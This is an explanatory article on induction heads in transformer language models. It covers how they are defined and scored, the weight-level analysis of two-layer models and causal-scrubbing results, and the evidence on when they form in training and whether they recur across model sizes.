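# Induction heads in transformers: the evidence, and whether the pattern recurs across model sizes

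## What an induction head does, and what it means for one to recur

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the head raises the probability that the token that followed it last time will come next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described such heads in two-layer models in 2021, and they and others have since reported them in much larger ones. Induction heads are therefore a convenient test case for interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks and want to know whether a mechanism worked out in a small model also appears in a large one, and if so, where.

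### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a number called a logit for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A correct token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats.

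A transformer runs its computation through a stack of layers; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. At every position in the text, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out representing the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every later layer can read what an earlier layer added, unless something deletes it. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

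The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own weight matrices and goes through the same steps:

1. At every position it multiplies the residual-stream vector by three matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value.
2. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one. Softmax turns these products into attention weights that add up to one.
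3. It averages the values, using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. The result goes into the residual stream at the current position.

Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that its attention weight on that token is high. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable, and the definition of an induction head has one condition for each.

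### The rule, on a sentence and on nonsense

Researchers write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B stand for any tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* with "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "sat", because that token followed the first "cat", and raises the logit for "sat". If the model then outputs "sat", the same rule yields "on", and likewise for the rest of the sentence.

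For the meaningless string *violin seven moss ladder violin seven*, the rule gives *moss* as the next word. "Moss" is not a likely word after "seven" in English, so the only basis for predicting it is the earlier *seven moss* in the same string.

The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. Olsson and colleagues found that a model became worse at predicting that "Potter" as its induction heads formed during training, because it now predicted "Dursley" again.

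One head cannot do this alone. Its attention weight for a token depends on what the residual stream holds at that token's position, which at first is only the token itself. For the head to pick out "sat" because "cat" came before it, an earlier layer must have recorded at the position of "sat" that the previous token was "cat". A previous-token head does this by copying information about each token into the next position. The induction head then computes its keys from the copied information, which is called K-composition. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

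### Why the standard test uses random tokens

On ordinary text, other processes can easily be mistaken for induction. A model may have learned in training that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", in which case it doesn't need an earlier occurrence of the pair. Elhage and colleagues also found a simpler kind of copying in one-layer models, where heads attend to any earlier token that could plausibly come next, whether or not it followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On a newspaper article, such a head would often copy the right word.

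A repeated sequence of random tokens rules out both explanations, because the model cannot have memorised the pairs and no token is a more plausible successor than any other. Elhage and colleagues call this probably the hardest test for these heads, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes it as a widely acknowledged way to define them.

However, the test shows only that a head can do literal induction, not what else it does on real text. A random string contains few matches for fuzzy induction, in which the earlier item only resembles the current one in meaning, sound or role. A head that specialises in fuzzy induction could therefore score poorly and still do something very similar to literal induction in an ordinary document.

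### Scoring a head

Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The paper's wording of prefix matching is muddled, even after a published correction, because in one clause the head attends to tokens that the current token *followed*, instead of the token after the earlier occurrence.

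The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to that target. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an explicit formula for a sequence of N tokens that occurs twice in a row:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a(N+k \to k+1)$$

Here $a(p \to q)$ is the attention weight from position *p* to position *q*. The *k*-th token of the second copy is at position N + *k*. The same token is at position *k* in the first copy, so the target is the next position, *k* + 1. A perfect head scores 1. With N = 1,000, as in that paper, a head that spread its attention evenly over everything up to the current token would score about 0.0007.

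Olsson and colleagues compute the copying score from 25 random tokens. They convert the head's output directly into logits, measure what share of the total increase goes to the token the head attends to, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* instead derives its measure of copying from the head's weights, while *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) intervenes on each head and records the effect on the probability of the next random token. These measures may not rank heads identically, although Olsson and colleagues found that their score agreed well with a weight-based one in small models without MLPs.

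The copying condition excludes some heads that would count as induction heads by attention pattern alone. In their models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit.

Both scores are continuous, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) looked at GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and accepted two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, which were among the five highest on prefix matching and among the twenty that contributed most to the correct next token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both scores, and 7 of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. But a 95th-percentile cut-off always selects the top 5% of heads on each score, however weak they are in absolute terms. If the two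 scores were unrelated, two or three of the 1,024 heads would pass both cut-offs by chance. Counts from studies with different cut-offs are therefore poor evidence about whether larger models have more or fewer induction heads.

### Removing a head, and measuring what the model loses

The scores describe what a head does on an artificial input. To test whether the model depends on the head, researchers use ablation, which means running the model with the head's output removed or replaced and measuring what gets worse. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation with its value on another input. The choice of method can change the result, because a vector of zeros may be an input that later layers never received in training, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to what the head does.

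Olsson and colleagues mostly used a variant they call pattern-preserving. They record all attention weights in a normal run, then remove the head in a second run while forcing every later head to keep its recorded weights. This isolates the head's contribution to the content that later heads move. It would also understate the contribution of a previous-token head, which affects induction only through a later head's attention weights.

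The measure that gets worse is usually one of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read earlier in the same text. The term covers two different measurements. One tracks how the loss changes along the context. Later tokens are easier to predict than early ones, and the in-context learning score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. (Olsson and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their values are negative.) A score of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean. The score leaves out any improvement within the first 50 tokens, and Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten.

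The other measurement is few-shot learning. The prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by an unsolved one, and the researcher records how often the model completes it correctly. Olsson and colleagues expect the two measures to go together on average, but a model can improve on one without improving on the other. For example, repeating a surname from the previous page lowers the loss at token 500 but doesn't help with translation. The claim that induction heads "drive in-context learning" therefore means different things depending on which of the two a study measured.

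### Four ways for a circuit to recur

The universality hypothesis is the idea that different networks learn analogous features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020, compared the alternative to a world in which every species had an unrelated anatomy and biologists had little reason to study more than humans and a few domestic animals. For induction heads, "the same circuit recurs in larger models" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

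The least demanding claim is about behaviour, namely that larger models also contain heads that pass the prefix-matching and copying tests. This is easy to check at any model size because it only requires running the model on random tokens.

The stronger, mechanistic claim is that the weights also implement the behaviour in the same way, through K-composition with a previous-token head. Matching behaviour does not guarantee this. Elhage and colleagues point out that models whose residual stream contains positional information can use a second induction algorithm, in which an earlier head fetches the *position* of the previous occurrence and a later head attends one place beyond it. Both algorithms would pass the random-token test. Reading the weights would distinguish them, but that is much harder in large models with MLPs, which is why Olsson and colleagues used a behavioural definition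 instead.

Researchers can also mistake one mechanism for several. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran an automated search for the circuit behind a literal copying task in five models of the open Pythia family, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits. Within a given model, these circuits contained different connections. Yet connections found with one set of tokens also worked for the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the token sets preserved at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Two lists of components that don't match are therefore poor evidence of two mechanisms. The study compared searches within each model, so it does not settle whether the five sizes share a mechanism.

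Finding induction heads in a model doesn't show that they are causally important. A 40-layer model might contain textbook induction heads whose removal hardly affects its loss, because other heads do the same job or the model has better ways to predict the same tokens. Testing this requires ablation, and the result may depend on which of the two measures of in-context learning is used.

Finally, recurrence can mean that the heads sit in the same position in the network. Position should be expected to vary somewhat even between models of the same size. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained the same architectures up to 50 times each from different random starting points and looked for matching attention patterns between the copies. Most heads had their best match at about the same depth, but in the middle layers the matches were looser and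 often came from a neighbouring layer. The study covered all heads, not just induction heads, in models of at most 12 layers, but it suggests that a shift of one layer between two models is very little evidence against recurrence.

### Three hypotheses about depth

"The same position" is ambiguous once models differ in their number of layers. Take head 5.5 of GPT-2 small. The label counts layers from zero, so the head lies in the sixth layer of twelve, at a relative depth of 6/12 = 0.50. Its counterpart in a 40-layer model could be in very different places:

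| Hypothesis | 12-layer model | 40-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer number | layer 6 (relative depth 0.50) | layer 6 (relative depth 0.15) |
| Fixed fraction of depth | layer 6 (relative depth 0.50) | layer 20 (relative depth 0.50) |
| No fixed place | layer 6 (relative depth 0.50) | any layer from 2 to 40 |

There is some reason to expect each of these. The circuit needs only one earlier attention layer, so training could build it near the input however deep the network is, which favours a fixed layer number. If induction in large models works on more abstract representations, and deeper models build those over more layers, the heads should sit later in proportion to the model's depth. Every layer can use the output of any earlier layer, so the architecture doesn't fix the depth of the two heads or the distance between them. The only hard limit is that an induction head of this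 kind can't come before layer 2, because it needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Comparing models of similar depth cannot separate the hypotheses. Going from 12 to 16 layers, the predictions are layer 6 and layer 8, a difference not far outside the variation that Bali and colleagues saw between copies of one architecture. Very shallow models also leave hardly any room for the hypotheses to differ, because an induction head in a two-layer model has to be in the second layer, which is also the last.

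Another complication is that a large model has many induction heads. As models get larger, the earliest head could stay at the same layer number while most of the others move deeper. A study that reports the first head above a threshold would then support a different hypothesis from one that reports the median, even with the same data. Multi-step retrieval makes the problem worse because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one and has its own depth.

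## Reading the weights of two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of very small language models and from this worked out how an induction head operates. The models had zero, one or two layers, usually with 12 heads per layer, and no MLPs.

An MLP applies a nonlinear function to its input, so one can't merge the matrices before it with the matrices after it. An attention-only model has no MLPs, and its main nonlinear step is the softmax that produces each head's attention weights. (The model also has a normalisation step, most of which the paper absorbs into neighbouring weights.) If researchers record the attention weights during a run and hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. Researchers can then write the logits as a sum with one term for each path through the model, where each term is a product of matrices that they can compute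 and inspect.

This analysis leaves out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues call the omission a major weakness. Induction can work without MLPs, though. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, on a synthetic version of the task, and the model learned to predict an item's label from earlier item–label pairs.

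### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head has four weight matrices, but they act in two pairs. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position *i*. The head's attention score from position *i* to position *j*, before the softmax, is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\,x_j$ to the residual stream at position *i*, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The query and key matrices appear only in the product $W_{QK}$, and the value and output matrices only in $W_{OV}$.

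In a one-layer model, $x_i$ is simply the embedding of the token at position *i* (leaving aside position for now). That is $W_E t_i$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $t_i$ is a one-hot vector: a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. A final matrix, $W_U$, converts the residual stream into logits. Substituting these gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

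- The **QK circuit**, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention score for every pair of current token and earlier token.
- The **OV circuit**, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives the change in every token's logit when the head attends to a given token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but every entry has a plain meaning. Elhage and colleagues looked through the largest entries and found, for example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep", which raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers found many errors of this kind, which occur because the QK and OV circuits are separate.

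The QK circuit also shows why one layer falls short. In *violin seven moss ladder violin seven*, a head at the second "seven" can score "moss" only by how well the two words go together in general. (Later proofs show that a single layer can't solve the general problem unless it is very large.)

### Three kinds of composition

In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read a residual stream that already contains the output of the first-layer heads. That output can affect a later head in three ways:

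- **Q-composition** changes the query, so the current position can search for something other than its own token.
- **K-composition** changes the key, so an earlier position can match on something other than its own token.
- **V-composition** changes the value, and so what the later head copies once it attends somewhere.

Q- and K-composition make new attention patterns possible, whereas V-composition only chains two movements of information together. Elhage and colleagues call a pair of heads chained this way a virtual attention head, because it behaves like one head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. They tested whether virtual heads mattered by running the model several times with fixed attention weights, each time allowing paths through one more head. In the two-layer model they studied, paths through two heads reduced the loss very little. They suspected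 that such paths would matter more in larger models.

### Deriving the induction head

The circuit starts with a previous-token head in the first layer. To attend one place back regardless of the tokens, this head needs information about position. The models in the paper provide it by adding a position vector, made of sine waves, to the input of every query and key. Moving one place along the text applies a fixed rotation to this vector, so $W_{QK}$ can contain the rotation that makes each position match the one before it.

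Suppose the head puts all its attention on the previous token. After the first layer, and ignoring the other heads, the vector at position *j* is

$$x_j = W_E t_j + W_{OV}^{p}\, W_E\, t_{j-1}$$

where *p* marks the previous-token head. The vector now represents both the token at *j* and the one before it. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the second part as a remapping. In "The cat sat", the information stored at "sat" is a transformed version of the vector for "cat", so later heads can tell "the previous token was *cat*" apart from "this token is *cat*".

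A second-layer head then computes its keys from $x_j$. If its query still comes only from the embedding of the current token, the attention score has two terms:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\right) t_j \;+\; t_i^\top \underbrace{\left(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{p} W_E\right)}_{M}\, t_{j-1}$$

The left-hand term compares the current token with the token at *j*, as in a one-layer model. The term with *M* compares the current token with the token before *j*. If *M* has large positive entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, the score is high when those two tokens are the same. The head then attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and if its OV circuit copies, it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

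### A numerical example

Suppose the sequence is A B C A and the embeddings are one-hot vectors, with A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that the previous-token head stores its copy in three separate dimensions, and that *M* is 5 times the identity matrix, so a match adds 5 to the score and a mismatch adds nothing. The left-hand term is zero. The query at the last A is the vector A.

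| Position | Token | Stored previous token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none: (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A: (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B: (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C: (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on B is $e^5/(e^5+3) \approx 148.4/151.4 \approx 0.98$. If the OV circuit also multiplies by 5, the head adds about 4.90 to the logit of B, 0.07 to A and 0.03 to C. With no other contributions to the logits, the model predicts B with a probability of about 0.98.

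Without the previous-token head, a head that matched identical tokens would attend to the two As and predict another A.

A match score of 5 is enough here because B competes with only three other positions. In the 2,048-token context that Elhage and colleagues used, the same score would give B less than 7% of the attention, and B would need a score of about 11.5 to get back to 98%. If the current token had not occurred before, the toy head would spread its attention evenly and copy a little from every position. In such cases, the trained induction heads instead attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

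### Checking the trained weights

According to the derivation, an induction head's OV circuit should copy, and its *M* should match identical tokens. Each matrix has billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is an input that a matrix simply multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, the input is a weighted mix of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to the mix raises the logits of that same mix. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, whereas a copying matrix should have mostly positive ones. The calculation takes little compute because each head works in only 64 dimensions, so the non-zero eigenvalues of the 50,000 × 50,000 matrix are also those of a 64 × 64 matrix.

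By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying heads. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the OV circuit and the K-composition term of the QK circuit.

The test can mislead. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token *lowers* that token's own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average, because the eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum. Elhage and colleagues accept this and treat the test as strong evidence, but not proof. Checking the tokens one by one can give a more mixed picture. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined induction heads in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. In one representative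 head, the map from attended token to logits looked diagonal on a random sample of 26 tokens. Over the whole vocabulary, the attended token got the highest logit only about one time in five.

Elhage and colleagues later had to correct the diagram that had pointed them to the induction heads. It was supposed to show how strongly each second-layer head composes with each first-layer head. For K-composition, the measure was

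$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{p}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}^{p}\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A bug in their software multiplied the matrices in the wrong order. Reordering them in this way doesn't change the eigenvalues, but it does change the norm. The faulty number was high mainly when the later head's query used the same dimensions that the previous-token head had copied from, which is what induction requires, and it filtered out most other kinds of composition.

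In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The original text had said that the only significant composition in the model was with one first-layer head. Even this example, chosen for its simplicity, was therefore more complicated than the minimal circuit.

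The bug is also relevant to the concern that the evidence is circular. Elhage and colleagues selected the heads by their K-composition and then presented properties of the K-composition term as confirmation. They replied that strong composition gives no reason to expect *positive* eigenvalues, and this mostly holds after the correction. The faulty measure favoured heads with large eigenvalues, but it could not have favoured positive ones, because a matrix and its negative have the same norm. The heads' behaviour on repeated random tokens is separate evidence.

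### The same behaviour from other mechanisms

K-composition with a previous-token head isn't the only way to get this behaviour. The second algorithm that Elhage and colleagues mention is available to models that keep position in the residual stream. GPT-2 is such a model: it adds a position vector to each token's embedding at the input, so heads can copy positions from one place to another. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* sets out the steps, which on A B C A are as follows:

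1. At the last A, a duplicate-token head in an earlier layer attends to the first A, because the tokens are the same. It copies the *position* of that A, which is 1, into the residual stream at position 4.
2. The induction head computes its query from the copied position (Q-composition) and rotates it forward by one place, to position 2.
3. The keys are ordinary position vectors, so the head attends to position 2 and copies B.

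Both mechanisms pass the random-token test, but removing the previous-token heads should break only the K-composition circuit. In that circuit, the earlier head is a previous-token head that acts at B, before the second A appears. The position-based circuit has no previous-token head, and its earlier head acts at the second A.

The mechanism a model can use depends on how it handles position. Elhage and colleagues' models put position only into queries and keys, where heads can't copy it, so these models can't use the position-based circuit unless they reconstruct positions in some other way. The same is true of models with rotary attention, including Meta's Llama models and many other recent ones. Findings about how induction heads are wired in GPT-2 may therefore not apply to Llama, even if the heads in both score equally well.

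Masked diffusion models combine the two kinds of composition. The position to be filled holds only a mask token, so there is no current token to search with. *Induction in Both Directions* found that a first-layer head copies a neighbouring token into the masked position and does the same at the earlier position that holds the answer. The induction head then matches the two copies, using Q-composition for one and K-composition for the other. Some induction heads match on the previous token and others on the next one, which an ordinary language model can't do because the next token is not available to it.

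### How much of the behaviour the simple circuit explains

The eigenvalue test shows that the weights are suitable for induction, but not that the circuit accounts for everything the heads contribute. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to measure how much the circuit accounts for. The method relies on the idea that an explanation of a model implies which internal values are irrelevant to its behaviour. The researcher applies resampling ablation to those values, and if the explanation is right, the model should do as well as before.

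In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Chan and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They then selected web-text contexts ending in a token after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these contexts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the two induction heads a random other text as input. An explanation scores 100% if the loss stays at 0.160 when the induction heads receive only the information it specifies, and 0% if the loss rises to 0.213.

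The simple account makes three claims. The query comes only from the embedding of the current token, the key only from the previous-token head's copy of the previous token, and the value only from the embedding of the attended token. Chan and colleagues tested each claim separately and then all three at once, and refined the account step by step:

| Explanation | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All three |
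|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treats three first-layer heads as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allows for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

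The simple account recovers only 35% of the difference. Chan and colleagues call it "quite incorrect" for these heads, but the low total comes mainly from the query. In every row, the figure for all three together is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate figures (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36).

Much of the problem with the query comes from how the model stores the current token. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads' query weights adapted during training to the sum of the embedding and these copies, so an experiment that keeps only the embedding gives them an input they were not trained on. Three of the first-layer heads attend to every occurrence of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the current one alone because all the occurrences have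 the same embedding in the first layer. Accounting for these effects raises the score a lot without changing the rule that the heads follow.

The last three tokens add to the rule because matching two tokens is better evidence of a repetition than matching one. When "Dursley", split into " D", "urs" and "ley", comes up again, a head at the second "urs" can match on " D" as well as on "urs". This fits well with the corrected diagram from Elhage and colleagues, which shows a head that attends to several recent tokens. Saanum (2025) likewise found that when several earlier occurrences of a token had different continuations, some induction heads took into account what came before the matched token.

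The previous-token head also does not always attend to the previous token. After "a" or "an" it often attends two tokens back, and at a full stop it attends more than usual to the full stop itself. A crude list of such exceptions brought the total to 89%.

These percentages come from one small model on contexts selected to favour induction, and the scores are lower across all tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood, describes the two-head circuit as probably the best *short* description of what the heads do. Its author was unsure whether that description is mostly right but missing details, or covers only a small part of what the heads do. For this model, the first possibility looks better supported, because the refinements reach 89% while keeping the basic procedure of matching recent tokens and copying what came next.

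No comparable evidence supports either reading for large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large models form many induction heads, and that these too are built mainly on K-composition with a previous-token head, but they left the evidence to a later paper. That paper, by Olsson and colleagues, defined the heads by their behaviour instead of their weights. The Redwood researcher warns that if the two-head circuit is already an incomplete account of a two-layer model, we can't infer from a good score on random tokens how a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model works.

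## Watching induction heads form in models of different sizes

Where reading the weights is impractical, researchers can save copies of a model throughout training and check when its heads start to pass the random-token test. Olsson and colleagues did this for 34 models to find out whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in both small and large models. If so, the two should appear at the same point in training, and making induction heads easier to form should make in-context learning appear earlier.

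### The 34 models

Olsson and colleagues trained each model once. Two of their four series consist of small models with one to six layers, one series with MLPs and the other without. These models all have 12 heads per layer and saw about 10 billion tokens, with a snapshot roughly every 50 million. Another series changes how attention keys work, to test whether the link is causal. The full-scale series contains ordinary transformers with MLPs and covers a thousandfold range of sizes:

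| Layers | Parameters (without embeddings) | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 |
| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |

In the small models, the researchers could also track the weights. At each snapshot they measured how well the K-composition term matched identical tokens. For the full-scale models they tracked only the heads' behaviour, so those training curves don't show how the weights implement that behaviour.

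### An abrupt change early in training

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats at first, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and hardly changed for the rest of training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change and place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1–2% of the way through for the large models. In their technical details, the window for the small models is somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

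Before the change, the loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of a text, so the models gained little from a longer context. Afterwards it kept falling well beyond that point.

The change is big enough to show in the overall training curve, which averages over every kind of token. The loss normally falls more and more slowly as training goes on, but during the phase change it briefly falls faster, which leaves a bump in the curve. This is the only time in training that this happens. Many abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to change the curve visibly.

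Olsson and colleagues also checked whether the models' predictions changed in similar ways. They recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and reduced these losses to two dimensions, so that each model's training became a path on a plane. The paths looked alike across sizes, and they turned sharply during the phase change. In the Harry Potter passage, most of the affected tokens were in repeated text. For example, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had come up.

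Unlike deeper models, one-layer models form no induction heads, remain weak at in-context learning and have no bump in their training curve. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first diverge from that of the one-layer model at the phase change. This fits the hypothesis, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

### Giving a single layer what it lacks

A more direct test is to change the architecture so that one layer is enough. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at "sat" contains no information about the preceding "cat". Olsson and colleagues added that information by blending each key with the one before it, and called the result smeared keys:

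$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position *j*, and $\tilde{k}_j$ is the key the head uses. The model learns one extra parameter, α, for each head, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

If training pushes σ(α) close to 0, the key at "sat" is almost the same as the ordinary key for "cat". A head that attends to tokens identical to the current one will then attend from the second "cat" to "sat". Because the values are not smeared, the head copies "sat" without needing a previous-token head.

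If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might go through it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys did go through a phase change, and the two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an otherwise identical model without them.

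The smeared-key experiment is stronger evidence than the training curves of ordinary models, where anything that develops in the same window could be the cause of the improvement. The researchers changed one feature of the model and kept the training the same, and in-context learning changed along with the induction heads. The result also counts against the explanation that models learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which makes induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. The one-layer model improved sharply even though it has no second attention layer to combine with the first.

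The smeared-key experiment has limits, though. Smeared keys help with anything that depends on the previous token, and induction is only the most obvious example. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models may well use other mechanisms too. Their smeared-key models had only one or two layers, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about a model with 40.

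### What the snapshots of the large models can establish

The full-scale models have 15 snapshots each, or 14 for the largest, and the number of training steps doubles from one snapshot to the next. All have a snapshot at 2.15 billion tokens. The next two are at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion in the models with up to 16 layers, but at higher token counts in the 24- and 40-layer models, which used larger batches after the 2.15-billion mark. Each large model therefore has at most one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. With so few points, a sudden jump is hard to distinguish from a gradual rise that takes twice as long, and two developments can appear simultaneous when one clearly came first. Olsson and colleagues say that this makes the coincidence in large models weaker evidence.

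All the models trained on a given dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, so a stretch of data full of repeated text could have set off the change in every model at once. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the phase change in the same way, which is evidence against this explanation. The large models had no such check.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, is a possible confound for the small models. It increased gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a warm-up that overlaps with the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. The paper's main text says the phase change doesn't correspond to any scheduled change in training, but the technical details mention the overlap. Warm-up alone can't explain the phase change, because the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no phase change, but it could have influenced the timing.

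The hardest objection to rule out is that other heads which depend on earlier heads may contribute to the improvement. Larger models have room for many kinds of Q- and K-composition that small models don't. If all of these develop in the same window, induction heads could cause most of the improvement in a two-layer model but only a small part of it in a 40-layer one, and the curves would look the same. The smeared-key result does little to answer this objection because it comes from models too small to have this variety. Ablating heads in larger models could settle this, but Olsson and colleagues had ablations only for the small models.

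The score's stability after the phase change is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling throughout training, so the model must also improve at the 500th token to keep the same 0.4-nat advantage there. Those improvements are presumably on tokens that are harder to predict, and they may require new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

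### The same development in Pythia and OLMo

All these models came from one company and had similar training data. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same development in the Pythia models, each of which has 154 public checkpoints. They studied sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens.

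Tigges and colleagues scored only the heads in the circuits for two tasks, one of which involves tracking names, and added up the scores within each circuit. The finding therefore covers when induction behaviour appears in those circuits, not every induction head in the model. Although there are 154 checkpoints, the ones closest to the event are at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, so the timing could differ between models by nearly a factor of two without anyone noticing. Even so, this is good evidence that the timing does not depend strongly on size over a fortyfold range. The Pythia models also share their training data, and Tigges and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to this family.

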